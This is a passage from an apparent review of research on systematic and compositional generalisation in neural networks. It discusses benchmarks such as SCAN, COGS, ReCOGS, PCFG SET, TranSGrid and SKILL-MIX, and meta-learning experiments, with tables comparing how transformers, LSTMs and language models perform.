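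Patel and colleagues increased the variety of verbs in the training data instead. The original "jump" split had only three verbs in combinations. The researchers added new verbs that followed the same grammar, such as "swim" and "clap", and removed other examples so that the training set did not grow. "Jump" still appeared only once, by itself. As the number of verbs increased, the accuracy of both transformers and LSTMs rose to nearly perfect. Transformers did well with as few as 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number. In a harder version with 100 verbs in combinations and ten words that each appeared only alone, the best transformer scored 94.5%.

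With more verbs in the training data, the network's representation of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs, which may be why the network treated "jump" like them. The added verbs helped only if enough of them appeared in several combinations. When a tenth of the verbs had 500 examples each and most of the rest had one, the transformer generalised poorly.

So a network can learn to use a word from one example, but only after it has seen many other words used in the same way. The network learns from the single example which action "jump" produces, and it learns everything else it needs from the other verbs. Counting only the examples of the new word therefore understates how much data the network needed.

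Further training can also undo the benefit. Patel and colleagues trained a transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then fine-tuned it on the original SCAN training set. The transformer did very poorly on "jump" when fine-tuning could change all the weights, but scored almost perfectly when fine-tuning could change only the layers that represent individual input words and output actions. The rules it had learned from 50 verbs were still useful, but unrestricted training on three verbs apparently overwrote them. These transformers had only two or three layers, so the result at most suggests that narrow fine-tuning might do the same to a language model.

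### What a high score on SCAN shows

Bastings and colleagues objected that a network can do well on SCAN without composing anything in an interesting way. It can move a pointer along the command and translate word by word, counting where it has to repeat something. It rarely needs to use what it has already written.

To test this, they removed the connection that feeds a network's previous output back into it. They also reversed the task to create NACS, in which the network receives the actions and has to write a command that would produce them. Earlier output matters in NACS because the right joining word depends on which verb the network wrote first. For a walk and then a jump, it can write "walk and jump" or "jump after walk". The table gives accuracy for the same recurrent design with and without the connection.

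| | Random | Length | "Turn left" | "Jump" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, with connection | 100% | 18.1% | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| SCAN, without connection | 100% | 17.8% | 90.8% | 0.7% |
| NACS, with connection | 99.8% | 17.2% | 55.9% | 0% |
| NACS, without connection | 51.2% | 2.0% | 16.9% | 0% |

The objection is convincing for the random and "turn left" splits. The cut-down network matched or beat the full one on SCAN but did far worse when the task ran in reverse. On the "jump" split, though, the simple strategy did not work by itself. The cut-down network got less than 1% right, and reached 99% only when eight "jump" combinations were added.

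A network that writes JUMP three times for "jump thrice" has applied "thrice" to a new verb, whether or not it used a pointer to do so. A high score on "jump" therefore shows behavioural systematicity within a very small language, but it does not establish representational systematicity. Nor does it predict success on other tasks. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) warns that designing a network specifically for SCAN can easily make it worse at more general tasks.

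### Separate tests for combination and length

*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder artificial task called PCFG SET, in which a network carries out nested instructions for editing a string of symbols. Six of the ten operations take one string and copy it, reverse it, repeat it, move its first symbol to the end (shift), exchange its first and last symbols (swap), or double its last symbol (echo). The other four take two strings and either join them in one of two orders or remove one of them.

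For example, the instruction "echo remove_first D K , E F" first removes the string D K, which leaves E F, and then doubles the last symbol to give E F F. Operations can be nested to any depth, and Hupkes and colleagues matched the length and depth of the instructions to those of real English sentences.

Their systematicity test withheld four pairs of neighbouring operations, such as "swap repeat", from training. The training instructions included both operations in other contexts, sometimes in the same instruction, but never "swap" directly before "repeat". For the productivity test, which measures length generalisation, the training instructions contained up to eight operations and the test instructions at least nine.

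| | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | 30% | 31% | 50% |

The drop on the systematicity test surprised Hupkes and colleagues because they had designed the whole task to require recombination. Performance may have dropped because the networks learn common pairs of operations as single units, which works only when every pair appears in training.

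Long instructions are also harder because they offer more chances for error. To separate this from length generalisation, Hupkes and colleagues compared the results with those of networks whose training had included long instructions. The transformer did worse without that training at every number of operations, so its low productivity score reflects a failure to generalise. The other two designs scored similarly with and without it, which suggests that instructions with many operations were difficult for them even after training.

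Hupkes and colleagues took their training settings from translation research without tuning them, and cautioned against treating the scores as general facts about the three designs. Róbert Csordás and colleagues later supported this caution by showing that simple changes to training improve transformers' systematic generalisation, as the next section describes.

### Transformers and language models since 2025

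*A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that small transformers trained from scratch solve SCAN's ordinary split but fail on longer sequences and new templates. In *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025) automatically found templates in the training commands and replaced some words with numbered slots, so that the network would treat different verbs alike. This improved on an ordinary transformer, but accuracy reached only 47.8% on "jump" and about 20% on "around right".

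Other methods do much better. Katrapati and Shrivastava note that some specialised designs and methods that generate extra training data come close to perfect scores. Practice on many small tasks, covered in a later section, also helps. However, the extra data can defeat the purpose of the test. One method that generates data, GECA, scores 82% on "jump" and "around right" according to *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), but Patel and colleagues point out that it adds combinations containing "jump" to the training set, so the network no longer has to generalise from the word alone.

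Pretrained language models don't automatically solve the problem either. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on SCAN. When the models learned by imitating correct answers, they scored 11.9% and 18.4% on the length split, and 69.0% and 78.1% on "turn left". Further training with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and is rewarded according to how good each one is, raised the best scores to 23.4% on the length split and 79.1% on "turn left". The best recurrent networks of 2017 had scored 20.8% and 90.3%.

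Fu and Liu found that the models trained only by imitation often defaulted to combinations that were common in training. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency and helped most on commands slightly longer than those in training. Fu and Liu did not test "jump".

Both models are small by 2026 standards, and their scores after fine-tuning are weak evidence of what a leading model could do, especially if it can write out intermediate steps. Scores for leading models on SCAN or PCFG SET are hard to find, and a good result on "jump" would be difficult to interpret. A leading model's training text contains "jump" in a vast number of English sentences and may well include SCAN itself, which has been public for years. A fair repeat of the experiment would need an invented verb and a new set of commands.

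## Can a network handle sentence structures it was never trained on?

In SCAN, "jump" was a new word in a familiar kind of command. The reverse problem is a new structure made of familiar words. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tested networks on both problems with English sentences. The networks handled some of the new words but almost none of the new structures. Later work showed that part of the failure came from the training settings and from the notation required for the networks' outputs.

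### Hedgehogs and cakes on tables

A network trained on COGS translates a sentence into a logical form, a formula that records who did what to whom. For "A girl squeezed the strawberry", the formula is:

`*strawberry(x_4); girl(x_1) AND squeeze.agent(x_2, x_1) AND squeeze.theme(x_2, x_4)`

Each *x* stands for a thing or an event, and its number is the position of the matching word in the sentence, counting from zero. So x_2 is an act of squeezing, its agent is the girl, and its theme (the thing affected) is the strawberry. The asterisk stands for "the". An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected formula exactly.

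The training set of 24,155 examples deliberately omits certain combinations of words and structures, and the test covers 21 kinds of gap with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen of these are lexical, where the test uses a word in a structure that training showed only with other words. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". Some test sentences also put such a noun inside an embedded clause, so these cases test for strong systematicity, the highest of Hadley's three levels.

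The other three kinds are structural. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but modify subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two involve deeper nesting. Training sentences nest clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced") or prepositional phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table") at most two deep, while test sentences nest them three to twelve deep.

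On new sentences from the training distribution, the networks scored 96–99%. On sentences testing the 21 gaps in the training data, a transformer averaged 35%, an LSTM 32%, and an LSTM that read the sentence in both directions 16%. The networks scored at or near zero on all three structural cases, even at nesting depths of three to five, which people can follow.

Training on 100 examples of each new word instead of one raised the lexical scores but not the structural ones, and a transformer five times larger did no better. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) explains why the cases in *COGS* differ so much in difficulty. In the lexical cases, the network only has to put a word into a fixed template it learned in training, but a new structure needs a formula for which it has no template.

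### From 35% to 81%

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, suspected that researchers had been training transformers badly. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, a common method that ends training once the network stops improving on a validation set. Their validation sentences came from the training distribution, where networks soon reach nearly 100%, so training ended while accuracy on the kinds of sentences left out of training was still rising. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, that accuracy rose from 35% to 65%.

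Further changes brought the score to 81%. One adjusted the relative size of the numbers that represent a word and those that represent its position, which a transformer adds together. Three ways of scaling them all gave 100% on ordinary test sentences, but 62%, 78% and 80% on those that tested gaps in the training data. The original set-up was also sensitive to the random seed, and changing it from 1 to 2 cut the score to 2.5%.

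The same approach worked on PCFG SET, the string-editing task from the previous section. The transformer's score rose from 72% to 96% on new pairs of operations and from 50% to 85% on longer instructions. Much of the improvement came from training about nine times as long. The rest came from reusing the same weights in every layer and from relative positional encoding, which marks how far apart two tokens are.

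Ordinary test scores were already perfect, so they could not have been used to find these settings. Csordás and colleagues had to use the generalisation set itself, and they warned that developing a model this way risks fitting it to that set. They recommended that future datasets include a separate validation set of new combinations.

The jump to 81% could come entirely from lexical cases, which make up 18 of the 21. A network that solves all of them and fails on every new structure scores 86%. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) breaks down the published results by case. The table shows three of the models, with accuracy in per cent. T5 and BART are language models from around 2020 that were trained on a large amount of English text before being trained on COGS.

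| | Modified subjects | Nested clauses | Nested phrases | Lexical cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues' transformer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 81 |
| T5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 97 | 83 |
| BART | 0 | 0 | 12 | 91 | 79 |

So better training had fixed the lexical cases but had not improved the structural ones. The zeros for T5 and BART are odd, though, because their pretraining text must have included many English sentences in which a phrase modifies the subject. But neither model had been trained to write the corresponding formula.

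### The same meanings in a different notation

Wu and colleagues argued that COGS partly tests details of its notation that have nothing to do with meaning. They trained small transformers and LSTMs from scratch, 20 times each, and changed one detail at a time.

The first change was to remove the characters "x_", which appear in front of every number and carry no information. In the training formulas, a comma is followed by "x" 44,846 times and by "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times. A network therefore learns to write "x" after a comma even where a name belongs. Removing the two characters raised the transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on names it had seen only in isolation and now had to process as objects. The overall score rose only slightly, from 81.3% to 83.6%.

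The nesting cases had a different problem. Deeper nesting makes a sentence longer, and because COGS numbers its variables by word position, longer sentences need numbers the network has never produced. Wu and colleagues added up to 3,072 long training examples by joining existing ones and renumbering the variables, without creating deeper nesting. Accuracy on deeper nesting then rose far above the best published results.

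Kim and Linzen's error counts also suggest that the networks failed on deeper nesting mostly because they did not generalise to longer outputs. In 90.3% of these errors, the network stopped writing too soon. After training on long outputs, the networks could handle the new depths.

Performance on modified subjects was harder to improve. In "Noah ate the cake on the plate", the cake is number 3 and the plate is number 6. In "The cake on the table burned", the cake is number 1 and the table is number 4. If the training data has modifiers only on objects, those modifiers appear only with fairly high numbers and never at the beginning of that part of the formula. Networks trained on the original data never put a modifier there in their outputs.

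Wu and colleagues tried several ways of breaking this link. In 5% of the training examples with prepositional phrases, they moved the object to the front of the sentence. In some, they also inserted the filler word "um" in various places, which shifts all the later numbers. Another version added participial phrases to both subjects and objects, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". The table gives accuracy on subjects modified by prepositional phrases.

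| Change to the training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Objects moved to the front | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| Objects moved to the front, and "um" added | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| Participial phrases, with their own label in the formula | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| Participial phrases, with the label for prepositional phrases | 88.7% | 82.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute most of the original failure to the numbering. The first two changes partly support this, since they raise the score above zero without adding any modified subjects in their normal place. But the large gains come from the participial phrases, which not only shift the numbers but also give the network examples of subjects with modifiers. In the last row, these examples even include the label the network will need, so the test is close to filling a familiar template with new words.

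The numbering also helped the networks in one way, because they could copy a word's position instead of tracking which thing was which. In *ReCOGS*, the revised dataset, Wu and colleagues replaced the positions with random numbers and accepted any correct answer, regardless of which numbers it used or how it ordered its parts. They kept the other repairs except the participial phrases. ReCOGS was harder than COGS overall. On modified subjects, the LSTM averaged 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%. Both networks did significantly better when Wu and colleagues restored the original numbering.

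Another rewriting, a version of COGS without variables, gave models much higher scores, but Wu and colleagues showed that it loses part of the meaning. It represents "A zebra needs to walk" as need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra)), which could also mean that one zebra needs a different zebra to walk. Some of the improvement therefore came from models no longer having to record that both mentions refer to the same zebra.

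COGS was also a narrow test of structure, with only three structural cases. In 2023 a group that included Kim released SLOG, which has 17 structural cases with 1,000 test sentences each. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) calls SLOG the current standard for structural generalisation. By that paper's count, six of the cases concern depth of nesting, four concern the position of modifiers, six concern questions with words such as "who" or "what", and one concerns the role that a noun plays inside a relative clause.

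SLOG also includes centre embedding, where one clause interrupts another, as in "the mouse that the cat chased escaped". *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) describes two ways of training a model to transform the syntax of sentences before it learns the task. Models trained in these ways scored 8 and 14 percentage points higher than T5 on centre embedding at least five levels deep. This suggests that relevant training can change a model's structural biases, although the experiment used SLOG's variable-free formulas, so the models did not have to keep track of variables.

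### When is a test fair?

A low score on modified subjects might mean that the network missed a rule that its training data supported, or that the data never supported the rule. Geiger, Cases and colleagues proposed in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019) that a test is fair only if the training data are enough to support the generalisation it requires. Ahmad Jabbar, Cleo Condoravdi and Christopher Potts built on this idea in *Distinguishing Fair from Unfair Compositional Generalization Tasks* (2025). Their criterion is whether the training data give the learner grounds for the expected answer.

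The hedgehog test looks fair by this criterion. Many other nouns appear in training both as subjects and as objects, which is good evidence that "hedgehog" can be either.

Every prepositional phrase in the COGS training data modifies an object, never a subject. This fits two rules: any noun phrase can take such a modifier, or only objects can. Nothing in COGS favours the general rule, and Wu and colleagues point out that natural languages often treat subjects and objects differently. A learner could reasonably conclude from thousands of these sentences that subjects never take prepositional phrases.

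Kim and Linzen's defence was that children probably don't hear modifiers in every position where they can occur, yet still learn a general rule. This is a good reason to want a network with the same tendency, but it doesn't make the data sufficient. A child has also heard other kinds of modified subjects, and Kim and Linzen call their version a simplification of the problem people face.

The participial phrases make the test fairer because they give the learner evidence that subjects can be modified. When these phrases have their own label, the network still has to apply that evidence to prepositional phrases, and the transformer did so only 24.7% of the time. That failure is more informative than the original score of zero, though the 24.7% figure is noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 38%.

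An unfair test can still usefully measure a network's inductive bias, but failing it shouldn't count as evidence that the network can't learn the rule the test's designers had in mind.

### Finding a combination instead of reading it

A COGS sentence specifies which parts to combine and how. Qi and colleagues argue that such tests leave out much of systematic generalisation, since solving a new problem often means working out the combination oneself. In TranSGrid, the board puzzle from the first section, the network has to find moves that turn one board into another, and any sequence that works counts as correct.

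There are ten operations. A row can shift left or right and a column up or down, with the digits at the edge wrapping round. Rows and columns can also change places with a neighbour in either direction, and a two-by-two block can turn clockwise or anticlockwise. Moves can interfere with one another, as in this corner of a board:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 3 | 4 5 6 |
| Turn the left block clockwise | 4 1 3 | 5 2 6 |
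| Turn the right block clockwise | 4 2 1 | 5 6 3 |
| Turn the left block anticlockwise | 2 6 1 | 4 5 3 |

The 4 and the 5 both moved and came back, so the final board doesn't show that they ever moved. Qi and colleagues collected twelve such sequences of three to five moves and put up to three of them in each TranSGrid problem.

They trained seven transformers from scratch on 30 million problems with reference solutions of one to nine moves. The largest did much worse on TranSGrid than on an ordinary held-out test. It solved only 15.8% of the hardest third of TranSGrid, but the reference solutions there had nine to twelve moves, so that figure largely reflects length. The problems with two of the special sequences are better evidence that interference itself causes trouble. Only 10.8% of them went beyond the training lengths, yet every network solved fewer than 40%.

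Qi and colleagues then made two easier variants, each restoring a simplification from older tests. The table shows the largest network's results with a single answer and with eight attempts, only one of which had to be correct.

| | One answer | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| TranSGrid | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| Moves in separate parts of the board | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| All moves but the last supplied | 65.3% | 78.4% |

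In one variant, the moves affect separate parts of the board, so each leaves its own visible trace and the network can work them out one by one. Qi and colleagues changed only the problems with up to nine moves, which make up three-quarters of the set, so the overall score understates the effect. The published counts imply that the network solved at least 97% of the altered problems, compared with at most 74% of the originals.

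The other variant supplies every move of a reference solution except the last. The network still has to work out how those moves change the board, but it no longer has to find them, much as a SCAN command already specifies the actions. The recovery is less convincing here, because with a single answer the network still scores 14 points below the ordinary test, and it catches up only when it has eight attempts at the missing move.

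TranSGrid meets the fairness criterion well, because each move has a fixed effect and a solution either works or doesn't. It is still unclear how much of the gap comes from harder puzzles. A comparison network trained on many sequences that partly cancel would help show this, as Hupkes and colleagues' comparison networks did for long instructions.

The gap between TranSGrid and the ordinary test also varied with the size of the network. It was 10 points for the smallest network, which did badly on both tests, and 39 points for one with 11 million weights. It then narrowed to 24 points for the largest, which had 88 million. That network is about one-ninetieth the size of the Llama model that Fu and Liu fine-tuned on SCAN, and it was trained only on these boards, so its scores are weak evidence of how a large language model would do.

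## Can practice on many small tasks make a network systematic?

The networks in the last two sections trained on one fixed task. Words such as "jump" and "hedgehog" meant the same thing in every example, so the training did not reward getting better at learning new words. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) instead trained a transformer on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own made-up language. They call this method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). In meta-learning, a network gets better at learning new tasks, not just at doing one task.

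### An episode with invented words

Each small task is called an episode. A program generates a hidden grammar in which four words stand for colours and three function words repeat or rearrange the colours around them. It uses the grammar to produce study examples with answers and queries without them. The table shows eight of the 14 study examples in an episode that Lake and Baroni used for testing.

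| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | YELLOW |
| fep | RED |
| blicket | PINK |
| gazzer | GREEN |
| blicket wif | PINK PINK PINK |
| blicket zup fep | PINK RED PINK |
| dax kiki blicket | PINK YELLOW |
| blicket kiki fep wif | RED RED RED PINK |

"Wif" repeats the colour before it three times. "Zup" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it. "Kiki" swaps what is on its left with what is on its right, and the last example shows that it applies after the other function words.

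In the study examples, "gazzer" appears only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN, but all ten queries combine it with other words. One query is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". The part before "kiki" gives GREEN RED GREEN, the part after it gives YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW, and swapping them gives YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW GREEN RED GREEN. This answer is six colours long, while no study example has more than four.

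During training, the network receives a query and all the study examples as one long input and writes a string of colours. The training procedure compares this output with the target answer and adjusts the weights. In the next episode, "gazzer" might be a function word and "wif" a colour. The rules also change, and some are odd. One turns "dax lug fep" into the colours for fep, dax, fep, dax and dax, in that order. Memorising word meanings therefore doesn't help, and the network has to infer them from the study examples. It also has to reproduce the answers to the study examples, a requirement that Lake and Baroni found important for successful training.

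They then froze the weights and tested the network on a grammar they had kept out of training. It had to work out the grammar from its input alone, much as a language model picks up a task from examples in a prompt. The network had only about 1.4 million weights.

### Comparing the network with people

Lake and Baroni gave the same test to people they recruited online, with words and colours assigned at random. They excluded five people who failed attention checks, leaving 25 participants. The study examples stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them. Participants answered 80.7% of queries exactly right, and 72.5% of those whose answers were longer than any study example. These figures slightly overstate accuracy, because the researchers also dropped answers from stages where a participant hadn't reproduced the study examples correctly within three attempts.

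People made two characteristic errors. They sometimes gave every word a single colour, as if "wif" were also the name of a colour, and they sometimes kept the colours in the order of the words, so that "fep kiki gazzer" became RED GREEN instead of GREEN RED. The table compares people's answers with answers sampled from the network's possible responses in the best of ten training runs.

| | People | Network |
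|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers on longer outputs | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors with one colour per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors on "kiki" that kept the word order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

When the network gave only its most probable answer, the same run scored 100%. The average over all ten runs was 92.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points.

The network's human-like errors are less impressive than they look, because Lake and Baroni trained it to make them. They knew how often people went wrong, and in 20% of cases they replaced the correct training answer with one generated to imitate these two kinds of error. The network still made the first kind far too often.

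In a second experiment, 29 other people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without seeing any examples. Seventeen of them followed the same pattern, using one colour per word, keeping the colours in word order, and giving a different answer for each instruction. Lake and Baroni then compared seven models by the probability each assigned to people's answers in the two experiments. The scores are logarithms of those probabilities, so a score closer to zero is better.

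| Model | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| MLC, trained for both experiments at once | −349 | −636 |
| Correct rules plus human-like errors | −357 | −1,009 |
| MLC, trained for each experiment separately | −358 | −693 |
| MLC, trained only on correct answers | −497 | −1,218 |
| Correct rules plus random slips | −539 | – |
| Ordinary transformer | −1,265 | – |
| MLC, trained only to copy study examples | −1,586 | −1,341 |
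| Random guessing, for comparison | −1,927 | −1,547 |

The ordinary transformer trained on just the 14 study examples and got every query wrong in all ten runs, so practice on other episodes made the difference. But in the first experiment, a symbolic model with the same human-like errors predicted people's answers about as well as MLC, so the comparison doesn't show that a network predicts people better than symbolic rules do. MLC had a large advantage only in the second experiment, where it had trained on other participants' answers and could learn habits that nobody had written into the symbolic model.

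### Results on SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni also turned the training sets of SCAN and COGS into episodes by shuffling the meanings of words. In one SCAN episode "walk" might mean JUMP, and in another LOOK. The table gives accuracy for the same transformer design with and without this practice.

| | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
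| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.00% | 99.94% |
| COGS, 18 lexical cases | 93.92% | 99.13% |

The shuffling puts "jump" into combinations such as "jump twice" during training, and Patel and colleagues objected to something similar in GECA. In MLC, though, the word's meaning changes from episode to episode, so the network can't learn from these commands what "jump" does. It can learn only that "twice" means doing whatever action "jump" stands for two times.

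The researchers also decided which words could swap meanings. In COGS, for example, 406 common nouns could swap with one another. This gives the network a ready-made category of noun, similar to the shared category that Classical theories have to assume, as Aizawa pointed out.

MLC got nothing right on SCAN's length split or on the three structural cases in COGS. Shuffling words never produces a longer command or a more deeply nested sentence, so the network had no practice with either. It scored 77.8% on longer outputs in the colour task, but those outputs were longer only than the study examples. The grammars it had trained on produced answers of up to eight colours, and the longest test answer had six.

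### Is the test still a test of something new?

Lake and Baroni say that their results answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge, because a standard network achieved human-like systematicity once they trained it for that skill. Two groups that reran the published networks disagree.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, first checked how new the validation grammars were. In 179 of the 200 grammars, the three function rules had already occurred together in training, though possibly with different words. The network might therefore have recognised a familiar set of rules and only looked up which words went with them. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lake and Baroni also tested 26 rules that appeared in no training episode, and their best networks applied them correctly more than 99% of the time.

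Woydt and colleagues then had the network answer every validation query ten times. On its three worst episodes it scored 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst one, "gazzer" meant "three times" and "fep" meant "twice", but the only study example with "fep" also contained "gazzer" and had six colours in its answer. The six colours show that "fep" doubles, since tripling twice would give nine, but the network often tripled instead. It also sometimes repeated one word and sometimes a whole phrase in commands that allowed both readings, although a study example supported one of them.

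These are the worst three of 200 episodes, and a typical network was right about 95% of the time on the full set. Judging by its file name, this network was the version trained on some deliberately wrong answers, so errors were to be expected. But Lake and Baroni did not train it to mistake "twice" for "three times".

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, avoided this problem by testing the version trained only on correct answers. They kept the study examples from the human experiment and generated 100 new queries, trying each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 queries, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

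One query that the network often failed is close to one it had passed. In the words of the episode above, it could answer "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", but when "fep" replaced the first "gazzer", it gave the intended answer in only 46% of assignments. Its success also depended on which colour belonged to the word that appeared only by itself. It was right 62% of the time when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow, although the colours are arbitrary labels. Lake suggested shuffling the study examples, and this raised the overall figure to 64%. The order of the examples was therefore part of the problem, but neither order nor colour would affect a systematic learner.

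Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the rule "repeat three times" to other numbers. Function words in training had always produced between two and eight colours, and the network couldn't learn to repeat a colour once or nine times. When they trained a new network without any rules that produced four colours, it couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times". This result is the most damaging to the idea that MLC teaches a general skill, because the network had practised with both smaller and larger numbers. Nobody has tested people on these new queries. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and for "repeat four times" it's hard to imagine otherwise.

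Lake and Baroni largely answer whether the network has learned to be systematic or has simply been trained on the kind of problem used to test it. A query such as "gazzer wif" is out of distribution relative to the 14 study examples, because none of them combines "gazzer" with anything. But the episode is in distribution, because the network has practised on thousands of others like it. They conclude that MLC works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, and that meta-learning alone won't let a standard network handle episodes that don't.

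Irie and Lake (2024) defend this as the purpose of the method in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*. They argue that ordinary training neither rewards systematic generalisation nor gives a network the chance to practise it, so researchers who tested such networks underestimated what networks can do. People may need practice too. Pre-school children seem able to combine two operations on a picture in ways that infants can't, and children get better at learning words as they grow. Ordinary text may also give language models some of this practice, for instance when an article introduces a new term and then uses it in several phrases.

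They concede that someone usually has to design the episodes, and that a network trained to combine parts in one kind of problem will probably not do so in a very different kind. They also know of no successful meta-learning model trained on the kind and amount of experience a child has, so the comparison with children remains a hypothesis.

Lake and Baroni found that in 2023 the language model GPT-4 correctly answered 58% of the queries in the human task when the examples ran from short to long, but 14% when they came in random order. Its general training had evidently given it some of the skill, but the skill was not robust. The result is too old to show what a leading model can do in 2026.

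Goodale and Mascarenhas also repeat Fodor and Pylyshyn's point that systematic behaviour still needs an explanation. A list of the sentences *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb* would produce systematic behaviour, but it would not explain why no mind has only three of the four. Lake and Baroni measured behaviour and did not look for structured representations inside the network.

MLC's training rewarded systematic answers, which partly explains why the network gives them. But this explains a tendency rather than a law, since the ten runs differed and the network failed on nearby queries. Practice made the network much more systematic within the family of tasks it had practised. This is an advance on the networks of 2017, but it falls well short of what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

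### From words to shapes

Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional-ARC*, extended the method from invented languages to coloured shapes on a ten-by-ten grid, a format they took from the ARC visual puzzles. Each episode has three hidden rules. One depends on an object's shape, one on its colour, and one on whether a particular second object is present. For example, L-shaped objects might move down one cell, green objects might flip, and any object that shares a grid with a grey diagonal might grow upwards.

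The 12 study examples show each rule by itself and each pair of rules together, twice each. The query then requires all three rules at once, as when a green L shares its grid with a grey diagonal. Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with 5.7 million weights on 82,908 episodes and tested it on 8,546 others. They kept the three-way combinations in the test queries out of the training queries. For example, a network might practise moving, rotating and reflecting an object, then have to move, rotate and extend one. This answers part of Woydt and colleagues' complaint about familiar sets of rules.

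For comparison, an easier version of the task included three examples of the exact combination the query required. An answer counted as correct only if every cell was right.

| Model | Combination shown | New combination |
|---|---|---|
| MLC, 5.7 million weights | 99.92% | 78.26% |
| Mistral-NeMO-Minitron, 8 billion weights | 95.71% | 0.70% |
| The same, with extra training at test time | – | 78.20% |
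| Llama-3.2-ReARC, 3 billion weights | 85.85% | 0.87% |
| The same, with extra training at test time | – | 73.70% |
| o3-mini, low setting | 64.04% | 0.53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08% | 2.66% |
| GPT-4o | 22.28% | 0.99% |

The Mistral and Llama models had been fine-tuned on ARC-style puzzles, and their developers' entry won the ARC Prize in 2024. The other three are general-purpose language models.

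The comparison favoured the small network, which had practised this exact kind of puzzle tens of thousands of times, while the general-purpose models were given it for the first time in their prompts. GPT-4o and Gemini also did poorly when the examples showed the right combination, so part of their difficulty was with the grids themselves. That explains less of o3-mini's failure, because its score fell from 64% to under 1% when the combination was missing from the examples. In more than 30% of its errors, it applied only one of the three rules. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their scores don't show how current models would do.

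Extra training on the study examples from the test episodes, which never show all three rules together, raised the specialist Mistral model's score from 0.70% to 78.20%. With some relevant practice, then, a large language model could score about as well as the small network.

The small network did well on more than one split, averaging 86.73% over four. It also reached 88.10% on a version with more directions and colours. But it relied heavily on seeing the rules in pairs. When Mondorf and colleagues removed the pairs from the study examples, average accuracy fell to 21.01% and varied widely between splits, whereas removing the single rules lowered it only to 75.27%. The network had mostly learned to add a third rule to two it had already seen working together.

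## When do models combine skills that they learned separately?

The small networks in the last section learned only from episodes researchers had generated, so anyone could check whether a test combination was new. A large language model's pretraining text is too vast to check, as the first section explained.

One way round this is to draw tests from so many combinations that the training text can't have contained most of them. SKILL-MIX, which Dingli Yu and colleagues published in 2023, lists 101 language skills, such as rhetorical devices and kinds of reasoning. The model must write a few sentences on a given topic that show several of these skills. There are 5,050 possible pairs of skills and about 79 million sets of five, each of which can be combined with any of 100 topics. Yu and colleagues set aside the most common skills and estimated that a random set of five, plus a topic, had an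 11% chance of appearing in two trillion tokens of text. A model that could only repeat combinations from such a text should therefore pass at most about 11% of the time. GPT-4 was the only model they tested that did better, although it may have trained on more text, which would raise the threshold.

Other researchers invent skills that no text contains, or train a model from scratch on data they know completely.

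### From three skills to five

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, used SKILL-MIX to test whether fine-tuning can teach smaller models to combine skills. They had GPT-4 write short texts, kept the 13,957 that earned full marks, and fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on them. Every skill appeared in texts that showed a single skill, but the texts that combined two or three skills used only 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48, which included logic, common sense and reasoning about other people's minds, never appeared in combination with another skill.

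The table shows how often each model earned full marks when it had to combine three or four of the 48 skills. The models had three attempts at each combination, and the best one counted.

| Skills per fine-tuning text | Llama, three skills | Llama, four skills | Mistral, three skills | Mistral, four skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| One | 5% | 1% | 20% | 5% |
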